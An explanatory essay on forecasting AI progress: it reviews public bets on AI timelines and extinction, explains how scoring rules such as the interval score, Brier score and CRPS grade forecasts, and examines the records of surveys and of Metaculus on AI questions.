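| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano's criteria, with no need to release the model |
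| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher | An error rate below 1%, in less than 120% of the time a person takes |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, including those a human driver prevented |

Two people accepted. Tomás B., a reader, took the 2026 bet at $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 against $500. These bets were for money, whereas the one in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* was only for credit as forecasters.

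### What the odds imply about credences

If a bettor risks s dollars to win w dollars and gives his side a probability p of winning, he expects to gain pw − (1 − p)s dollars. This is positive when p is above s/(s + w). If all four bettors cared only about expected money, the terms put the following limits on their credences.

| Bettor | Risks | Could win | Chance of winning must exceed | Credence in two or more milestones |
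|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Below 50% |
| Tomás B., 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Above 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% | Below 75% |
| Helm-Burger, 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | Above 75% |

These are bounds, and a credence can be far from its bound. When Barnett announced the takers, he wrote that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. He took it anyway because he still expected to make money. For example, if he thought he had a 40% chance of winning, his expected gain was 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300.

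People easily misread odds as statements of belief. One commenter wrote that Barnett and Besiroglu had bet against the milestones being more than 25% likely by 2030, when the correct figure was 75%. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced odds of $5,000 to $25,000 with "an implied probability of 16.67%". That is the probability at which the bet breaks even, and neither man had to believe it. Remmelt, who wins $25,000 if there is a crash by the end of 2026, at one point put the chance at 25% and later at 12.5%. The same bet had an expected value to him of $2,500 at the first estimate and -$1,250 at the second.

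### Did the bet contradict the 30% claim?

Several readers objected that someone could believe the 30% claim and still refuse both bets. One roughly agreed with the original post but wouldn't bet, because giving one hypothesis a 30% probability doesn't require giving a related one 70%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave imminent danger a 30% probability should give the milestones a much higher one.

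Whether that probability reaches 75% depends mostly on what the person expects if the short-timelines view is wrong. Suppose a reader gives that view 30%, and thinks that if it is right, two or more milestones are 95% likely by 2030. Let b be her probability for the milestones if it is wrong. She should take Helm-Burger's side only if

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7b > 0.75,

which requires b to be above 66%. If her b is 40%, her overall probability is about 57%. She should then refuse Helm-Burger's side and could profitably take Barnett's, even though she accepts the whole of the claim that Barnett meant to challenge.

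The even-odds bet had less demanding terms for a taker, but its deadline came less than a year into the post's window of three to seven years. The post's author also thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely in the world the post described. An AI might become dangerous through extremely good software engineering while understanding the physical world too poorly to drive a car.

Reversing the 3:1 odds would have tested the claim better. If Barnett and Besiroglu had risked three dollars for every dollar the taker risked, on an event close to "extremely dangerous" AI, the taker would have needed a credence of only 25%. Setting aside the difficulty of collecting the winnings, someone who believed the 30% claim should have accepted.

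### Why Barnett and Besiroglu conceded

In June 2022 Google announced that its Minerva model had scored above 50% on MATH. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Barnett, who had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems, then downloaded them and found that many needed only routine calculation. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are exactly the break-even points, so by his own estimate he could no longer expect to profit from either bet.

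OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and readers began saying that Barnett was about to lose. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each subject. Another reader pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, and Barnett answered that the condition concerned the cost of training one model, not of building the machine. He did not think he had lost yet, but he conceded on 16 March because he thought he would very probably lose and that a win would rest on a technicality. He had also written that he did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". Besiroglu conceded on 23 December without giving reasons in the notice, and both men paid.

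The people who took the bet would have won anyway, because language models passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad before the end of 2025.

Barnett's retrospective is harsh. He called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines, and went through the milestones one by one:

- On MMLU, guessing alone earns 25%, and the existing trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years.
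- Computing power for training had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years of that would easily have met the training-run condition.
- He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition.
- A program could pass all the APPS tests for a problem without being correct.
- Christiano might have exaggerated how hard it is to win gold at the Olympiad.
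- Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. Barnett had wanted a standard of roughly human driving and had not worked out what that meant in miles.

He still thought he had been right about the dishwasher robot. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he had made two separate errors. His timelines had been too long, and he had failed to notice that he would lose if past trends continued.

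The second error makes the loss weaker evidence of the first error. If the reader with a 30% credence in short timelines had thought the milestones 40% likely without short timelines, seeing them happen should raise her credence to 50%. If she had looked at the test questions and raised the 40% to 80%, her credence should rise only to 34%. One commenter argued that, since Barnett had conceded so early, he should now accept that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. His median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. The 2047 date was later because he expected delays from causes such as regulation and war.

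Other forecasters' answers partly support treating these as separate questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. It also says that long timelines need not come from expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Barnett had chosen benchmarks because people who disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the economy could accept them as neutral markers. That choice made the bet easier to arrange but left out much of their disagreement.

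### Bets and proper scores

A losing bettor pays the same amount however confident they were. Someone who gave "no more than one milestone by 2030" a 95% probability and someone who gave it 30% would each have lost $500 to Helm-Burger, but their Brier scores would have been 0.90 and 0.09, respectively.

The Brier score can be built out of bets. Suppose a bookmaker sells slivers of a ticket that pays $2 if an event happens, with one sliver at every price from $0 to $2. A forecaster who states a probability p buys every sliver priced below 2p dollars and none above. If the event happens, her total gain is 2p − p², which equals 1 − (1 − p)². If it does not, she loses p². Apart from the constant 1, these are the usual Brier penalties. An ordinary bet is a purchase at only one of those prices, so it shows only whether the buyer's credence is above or below the probability implied by that price.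 Offering her several bets at different odds would narrow the range in which her credence could lie.

The share of her wealth that a taker risks also affects what a bet shows about her credence. If she judges outcomes by the logarithm of her wealth, as a Kelly bettor does, and has savings of $3,000, she needs a credence above 82% to accept Helm-Burger's terms. With savings of $100,000, she needs only slightly more than 75%. One reader dismissed $1,000 as "basically nothing these days", and others answered that it would matter a great deal to them. A reader of Remmelt and Marcus's announcement similarly said that a bet's size relative to the bettor's means is a better sign of seriousness than its dollar amount.

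Some people bet for reasons other than money. Helm-Burger said his goal was to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously, and anyone with such a motive may accept a bet that loses money on average. Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility.

Unlike participants in a scored tournament, who can all answer the same questions, bettors choose their questions and opponents, and most people decline to bet. One reader thought the small number of takers might be evidence about "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett thought few people had noticed how weak some of the tests were. People with short timelines also had little reason to want money in 2030, so their refusals are poor evidence that they doubted their own forecasts.

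Another reason for refusing the bet was the wait. A commenter complained that the 2030 terms would tie up a taker's money for eight years for "a measly 33% return". If an investment grows by 5% a year, $1,500 becomes about $2,190 over that period, while a taker who set the stake aside in cash would have $2,000 if she won. She would therefore do better to invest the money even if she were certain to win. If the offerers set aside their $500 in cash, they need a 36% chance of winning to break even, rather than 25%. These costs disappear if the bettors keep their money invested and trust each other to pay.

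Long Bets, a service for long-term wagers, takes the money in advance. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, jefftk compared its terms with leaving the same money in a charitable investment fund. A bettor who is 60% confident breaks even with the fund on a six-year bet and does worse on anything longer. The break-even length is 16 years at 75% confidence and 32 years at 90%.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to avoid the wait with a series of two-year contracts, using a method from Besiroglu's *Tamay's Shortform* (2022). After a set period, both bettors privately report their current odds to an intermediary, who announces them at the same time. They can then settle based on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds. To discourage false reports, each bettor must accept further bets at the odds they reported.

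One critic objected that someone could win this bet without anybody having learned anything. Suppose two people bet at 50% when one believes 55% and the other 10%. If neither changes their mind, their later reports average 32.5%, and the second person wins. Another critic doubted that an opponent one already considers irrational would move toward the truth, and recommended finding short-term events on which the two bettors disagree.

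### Prepaid bets on catastrophe

Helm-Burger could collect because he had bet on "frightening progress" rather than disaster. Someone who bets in the usual way that AI will kill everyone can lose money but never win any, a problem the two sides can fix by having the optimist pay first.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan (2017) published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Under them, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky said he was trying to exploit that record to keep the world from being destroyed.

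If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he breaks even when $100 = (1 − p) × $200, where p is his credence in catastrophe, so he needs a credence above 50%. Most people prefer money sooner, which lowers the threshold. If he would normally want an extra 3% for each year he waits, paying $200 in 2030 is equivalent to paying about $136 in 2017, provided he survives to pay it. He then needs a credence above about 27%.

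Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause in AI development, later accepted similar terms. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The table gives the pessimist's break-even credence for both bets, treating the second as a four-year bet.

| Extra return wanted for each year of waiting | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, 4 years |
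|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

Caplan considered the second bet much better for him, since he would double his money in under four years instead of about thirteen. He added that people who fear AI should also like their side better than in 2017, because AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

Colbourn made another arrangement with a donor called Bruce, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion people were alive on that date. Ignoring any preference for earlier money, his break-even credence depends on when he expected the catastrophe. If he gave the same probability to a catastrophe by each date, that probability had to be above one third. If he was sure he would have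 to make the first payment, he needed to think a catastrophe by January 2028 was more than 57% likely.

### Would a loan be cheaper?

Caplan described the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. At 5.5%, $100 grows to $200 by 2030 without a bet. If he would otherwise have invested the money, his opinion of AI hardly affects whether he should take the bet. Extinction would wipe out the investment as well as the winnings, and if humanity survives, the bet pays more than any investment returning less than 5.5%.

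The same reasoning applies to the pessimist. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and neither debt would matter if everyone were dead. He should therefore prefer the loan, whatever probability he assigns to extinction. The thresholds in the table apply only to a pessimist who has no cheaper way to borrow, or who has already borrowed all he can that way. Commenters on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer raised the same objection when others suggested prepayment, and one replied that a pessimist could take both the loan and the bet.

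The objection is stronger against Colbourn's bet with Caplan, which costs him about 19% a year after inflation if the world survives. Colbourn has said that banks won't lend to him because he has no stable income. He also wants a public bet to show how seriously he takes the danger, and he thinks a donation to PauseAI now is worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. A loan could pay for the donation but would attract much less attention.

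Caplan said he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030. But someone who puts the probability at 50% has an even chance of living to repay the debt, and heavy borrowing could ruin her. Many pessimists also want to prevent the catastrophe, and a ruined reputation would make that harder.

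If the optimist pays first, the pessimist may have spent everything by the time repayment is due. The optimist can ask the pessimist to lock up enough money to cover the debt, but a pessimist who locks up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. Bruce published a legal template that might make such promises easier to enforce, but warned that it guarantees nothing.

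## Ranges and medians in surveys of AI progress

Barnett and Besiroglu's bet depended on fixed thresholds, such as 90% on MATH. Many people who survey opinion about AI instead ask for a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year or the date of some achievement. Scoring rules for yes-or-no questions don't apply directly to these answers, but they can be extended fairly easily.

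### Scoring a range

Suppose the engineer predicts the best score any AI will get on a benchmark this year, and gives a 90% range of 30% to 50%. Over many such questions, about 90% of her ranges should contain the outcome. Counting hits is a poor way to score her, because she could answer "0% to 100%" nine times out of ten, give an absurd range the tenth time, and still have a hit rate of exactly 90%.

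The interval score also accounts for width. Garrabrant (2018), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, gives the penalty for a 90% range as its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed it.

| Best score at the end of the year | Penalty for "30% to 50%" | Penalty for "10% to 70%" |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20 | 60 |
| 52% | 20 + 20 × 2 = 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 | 60 |
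| 75% | 20 + 20 × 25 = 520 | 60 + 20 × 5 = 160 |

With a multiplier of 20, the engineer gets the best expected score by giving the 90% range she actually believes. Raising the top of her range by one point always adds one point for width, but it reduces her penalty by 20 points if the outcome lies above the range. The change therefore improves her expected score as long as she thinks the outcome has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above the range. She does best to leave a 5% chance above the range and, by the same reasoning, 5% below it. For a P% range the multiplier is 200/(100 − P), which is 10 for an 80% range.

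If her beliefs follow a bell curve centered on 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, her honest 90% range is about 24% to 56%, and reporting it gives her an expected penalty of 41. The expected penalty rises to 63 if she is overconfident and reports a range half as wide, and to 66 if she is too cautious and reports one twice as wide.

For quantities such as revenue, Garrabrant recommends measuring the width and the miss on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise the lower end of the range hardly matters. On that scale, a range of $10 billion to $40 billion is two doublings wide, and an outcome of $80 billion misses it by one doubling. The penalty is 2 for the width plus 20 for the miss, or 22.

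### Scoring a whole distribution

The interval score doesn't depend on how a forecaster spreads her probability inside the range. The continuous ranked probability score uses the entire distribution. It is calculated by splitting the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the score be above 41%?", "Will it be above 42%?") and adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

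Suppose the engineer gives a 25% chance to a benchmark score of 40%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 25% chance to 80%. For any threshold between 40% and 60%, she gives a 75% chance that the score will be higher, and for any threshold between 60% and 80%, a 25% chance. If the score is 60%, the squared gap is 0.25² for every threshold across those 40 points, so her penalty is 40 × 0.0625 = 2.5. If the score is 80%, her penalty is 20 × 0.25² + 20 × 0.75² = 12.5.

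A colleague who says only "60%" gets penalties of 0 and 20 for the same two outcomes, because the rule reduces to the absolute error when a forecast is a single number, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. If the engineer's probabilities are right, her expected penalty is 7.5 and her colleague's is 10.

Both rules are proper, but the interval score penalizes distant misses much more heavily. Once the outcome is beyond everything the engineer thought possible, each further percentage point adds one to her continuous ranked probability score and 20 to the interval score for a 90% range. Forecasts of dates work the same way, with years in place of percentage points. A grader can also partly score a date forecast before the event happens by treating each year that passes as a yes-or-no question.

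### Why a median cannot show calibration

A forecaster who gives a median claims that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it. Scoring her by absolute error rewards an honest median but doesn't measure her confidence. Suppose two people both give a median of 62% for a benchmark score at the end of the year, with 80% ranges of 40% to 85% and 58% to 66%. If the score turns out to be 82%, both have an absolute error of 20 points, but their interval scores are 45 and 168, respectively.

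With enough questions, a grader can check whether about half the outcomes exceed a forecaster's medians. This tests only one point in each of her distributions, so she could pass while claiming near-certainty every time and missing by enormous amounts in both directions.

A group's median answer is even less informative about its members. It could be exactly right even if half of them guessed much too high and half much too low, all with very narrow ranges.

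### Carlini's readers

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make thirty forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked them for 90% ranges. Carlini (2025) published and criticized the answers the following February, although it was too early to grade them.

For one question, readers estimated a range for the percentage of other participants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would outscore in a widely recognized programming contest. Whatever the outcome, at most half of their ranges could contain it. Some ranges did not overlap, although anyone could have answered "0% to 100%".

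If no answer to a single question can fall inside more than half of the 90% ranges, that doesn't necessarily mean any forecaster is badly calibrated overall, because even sound 90% ranges sometimes miss. But Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across the survey. If the same limit holds on every question, the group's average hit rate can't reach 90%, whatever the outcomes.

One cannot tell from the answers which readers were overconfident. A few people gave ranges of about $300 billion to $500 billion for the value of the leading AI labs, while one gave $2 billion to $20 trillion. The narrow ranges may still contain the true value. Other readers were probably already wrong, because they thought AI would outscore fewer than half the contestants at best, and Carlini believed that OpenAI's o1 model could already beat half of them in some contests.

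*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a continuing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. If those are equal shares of the variance, every distribution is a bell curve, and the combined forecast is right, a typical expert's 80% range would contain the outcome only about 54% of the time, because it is too narrow and is centered on her own opinion. When experts disagree this much, each should widen her range unless she has a reason to trust herself over the others.

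Carlini said he might start resolving questions in 2026 if the answers were clear. He does not appear to have published any grades so far.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In another survey, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected one-year forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group expected much faster AI progress than the general public did.

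Epoch AI published the results. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. SWE-Bench Verified tests software repairs, Cybench tests hacking skills, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics. Revenue is the annualized total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "Public concern" is the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

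| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
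| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If the medians were well calibrated and the questions independent, five or more outcomes would be above the median 23% of the time, so the count is not evidence of bias. The sizes of the errors are more informative, especially on Cybench and revenue.

The ranges were optional, and between 35% and 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid one. About 77% of all the ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80% and far better than Carlini's readers could have done on the contest question. But people who volunteer a range may be more careful than those who do not. The 906 ranges also covered only seven outcomes, so a surprise on revenue affected 111 ranges at once.

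The organizers also scored individual forecasters, and scores on the public leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. Neither Epoch AI's analysis nor the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains the scoring rule, so readers can't tell from either how heavily it penalized confident but wrong forecasts. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

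A group median can make forecasters look more accurate than they were, as it did for FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups gave a median of 40%, which was nearly perfect. Because respondents started with different information, their leaderboard ranks are also hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before the announcement.

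Benchmark outcomes are also not fully reliable. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The hit rate in the table may still be based on the earlier figure. OSWorld's developers had changed most of its tasks in July, and the final RE-Bench score covered only five of that benchmark's seven problems.

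### Risk levels and revenue

The survey also included yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI made all three changes. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, so a fourth question about it could not be graded.

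Revenue produced the largest error relative to the forecast. The organizers had told respondents that the three companies' annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, but this relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who started from $4.7 billion and reached $16 billion was assuming that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which removes roughly half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

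Another group made nearly the same mistake about revenue. In a February 2025 snapshot, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists a revenue forecast of $16.3 billion from eight people. On FrontierMath, however, fifteen Metaculus forecasters predicted 65.7%, far above the eventual score, so the revenue error does not show that Metaculus forecasters underestimated AI in general.

### Early signs from 2026

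The AI Futures Project and AI Digest closed their next survey on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. The organizers do not appear to have published interim results.

Some forecasts made elsewhere at about the same time already look too low. A staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described on the blog Planned Obsolescence their forecast of METR's "time horizon". This is the time an expert would need for a software task that AI has a 50% chance of completing. In January the writer's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and the writer raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

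Even the outcome of this forecast would be hard to establish. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. If METR reported 35 hours with an interval that wide, a grader could not be sure whether the forecast had succeeded.

METR also measures the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which is a stricter test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The three medians were close, but AI had already reached three hours in April, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, one of the institute's panelists.

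### Todd's review

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb for the leaders is that events they predicted within six months took six to eighteen months, which roughly fits Amodei's prediction about code.

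Todd compared his own and other people's predictions with the results so far, without using a scoring rule. He had published an article in March 2025 on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, and he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that August.

| Question | Earlier forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
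| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected higher scores on both benchmarks than most of the panel did. But AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, a higher score than he predicted for a year later. The claim that "almost everyone" was too slow therefore depends partly on which forecasters are counted.

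The mathematics forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median of 2054 was 28 years too late. The median doesn't show how confident they were, since some of them could have given a substantial chance to the 2020s. Todd's own forecast is easier to score. He had given a 7% chance by December 2027, so he received a penalty of 3.8 bits when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems each with a $1 million prize.

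Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within his ranges or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, even if the questions were independent.

Todd checked the forecasts before the year ended, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A benchmark record can only rise, so by October a forecast for December may already have proved too low, but nobody can yet show that it was too high. Todd suspects his own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was too optimistic, but it can't count as a miss until the year is over. The same problem affects the early evidence about time horizons. AI Digest's 2025 questions avoid it because the organizers graded all of them at the end of the year. The FrontierMath forecasts were still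 too low, since a score of 94% had far exceeded them months before the deadline.

Some well-known forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. In July they revised this to about 75%. However, they had expected the largest AI company to earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion.

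### Overconfidence, a wrong model or one surprise

A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow but centered in the right place will miss on both sides, so overconfidence alone does not push errors in one direction. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the medians in an earlier survey of AI experts by Katja Grace were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one 90% range had proved wrong. By contrast, forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mostly underestimated AI progress.

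A run of underestimates can come from a single surprise that affects every question. Suppose a forecaster gives sound medians for five benchmarks. If her errors are independent, the chance that all five outcomes exceed her medians is one in 32. Suppose instead that half the variance of each error comes from a factor common to all five, such as a better training method, and half from factors specific to each benchmark. If all the errors follow bell curves, the chance rises to one in six.

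The chance that all five outcomes exceed their medians is one in six because this happens only when the common surprise outweighs the worst of the five specific ones. The common surprise must then be the most extreme of six numbers with the same distribution, and each of the six is equally likely to be the most extreme. With ten benchmarks the chance is one in eleven, compared with less than one in a thousand if the outcomes were independent.

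Epoch AI found that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath were strongly correlated with those on the other three benchmarks, and suggested that all five may reflect a common "capability" factor. Most items in Todd's review plausibly depend on the same factor. Revenue also depends on it, because companies can charge more for better models.

There is also evidence that forecasters shared a mistaken model. Todd says that in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also missed that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. AI Digest's respondents overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report dangerous abilities, which affected their forecasts for Cybench and, to a lesser extent, the biological and chemical risk rating.

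A forecaster can recover from one surprise by starting the next forecast at the new level, but a faulty model will keep producing errors in the same direction. The time-horizon forecasts of January and April 2026 fit the pattern of a faulty model, since the forecasters had already seen a year of rapid progress and still forecast too little. Underweighting the faster trend therefore explains these errors better than overconfidence does. But these forecasts concern closely related measurements, and their failure became visible early for the same reason that Todd's review is lopsided.

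More years of results would separate the explanations better than more questions in one year. A forecaster's questions might all depend so strongly on the pace of AI progress that her 90% ranges either all succeed or all fail in a given year. If she is perfectly calibrated, they will all succeed in about nine years out of ten and all fail in the other. A grader who sees only one of those years will overestimate or underestimate her accuracy, however many questions she answered.

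## Metaculus and the incentives of scoring platforms

By 2023 Metaculus had several years of resolved questions about AI, on topics from the abilities of new models to funding and export bans. Metaculus (2023) scored the forecasts on these questions in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions, answered by 2,052 people, and 88 questions about quantities or dates, answered by 1,114 people.

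Metaculus scored two combined forecasts. The community forecast is a time-weighted median of individual answers. The platform's weighted forecast gives more weight to people with better records, then moves the result away from the middle of the scale.

| | Yes-or-no questions, Brier score | Quantities and dates, continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
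| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast that assumes no knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The last row is a reference forecast of 50% for a yes-or-no question and an even spread over the permitted range for a quantity. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on quantities. The community beat the reference by 44% on quantities and 17% on yes-or-no questions, but an even spread is easy to beat if the range includes many values that nobody expects.

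### Is 0.207 close to chance?

Two months earlier, Grilo (2023) had written in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* that the community's AI forecasts "perform close to randomly". He relied on a Brier score of 0.237, which Metaculus's track-record page showed for one category of AI questions. The score across all topics was 0.126. Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions.

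Metaculus also argued that a mediocre score can come from hard questions. A calibrated forecaster expects a score worse than 0.207 on any event she gives a probability between about 29% and 71%. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus said that because the data could not rule out perfect calibration, nobody could conclude that the forecasts were near chance.

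That last step doesn't follow, because a forecaster who says 50% for each of 64 coin tosses is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any of them will land. The dispute was about discrimination, which a rough calculation addresses more directly. Suppose every community forecast had been either 29% or 71%. A score of 0.207 would then mean that about 45 of the 64 forecasts were on the right side of 50%. If the questions were independent, guessing by coin toss would do that well only about once in a thousand tries.

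Base rates weaken this result. In Grilo's data, 36.5% of the AI questions resolved yes, and a forecaster who said 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. If each of the 64 questions had the same 36.5% chance of resolving yes, a forecaster who always leaned toward "no" would get 45 or more right about one time in six. A general habit of expecting "no" could therefore explain a good part of the 0.207, although luck alone is a poor explanation for it.

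*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) found a community score of 0.2027 on AI questions, when perfectly calibrated forecasters with the same probabilities would have expected 0.2032. This suggests that the forecasters knew roughly how uncertain they were. A later post, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023), put the AI score at 0.210 and noted that someone could match it by saying 54.2% for everything that happened and 45.8% for everything that didn't. Forecasts with that score could still be quite useful, though the comparison makes them sound almost worthless. A calibrated forecaster who says 70% or 30% every time also expects 0.210.

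The result also depends on when the forecasts are scored. Grilo reported a community score of 0.126 across all topics, but one of Grilo's readers found 0.092. The reader used the forecasts standing when each question resolved, while Grilo averaged over the whole time each question was open.

Prize money did not clearly improve Metaculus's record on AI questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Metaculus's weighted forecast beat an even spread of probability on about 70% of them, and its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about quantities and dates. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, the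 errors roughly canceled and Prieto found no bias. He doubted that some of the measures were very informative about AI, such as one that tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, some of which lacked the graphics chips used to train AI models.

### The record since 2023

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) reported a community Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. That is far better than 0.207, but it isn't specific to AI, so it doesn't show that forecasts about AI have improved. Metaculus does not appear to have published a newer score for AI questions alone.

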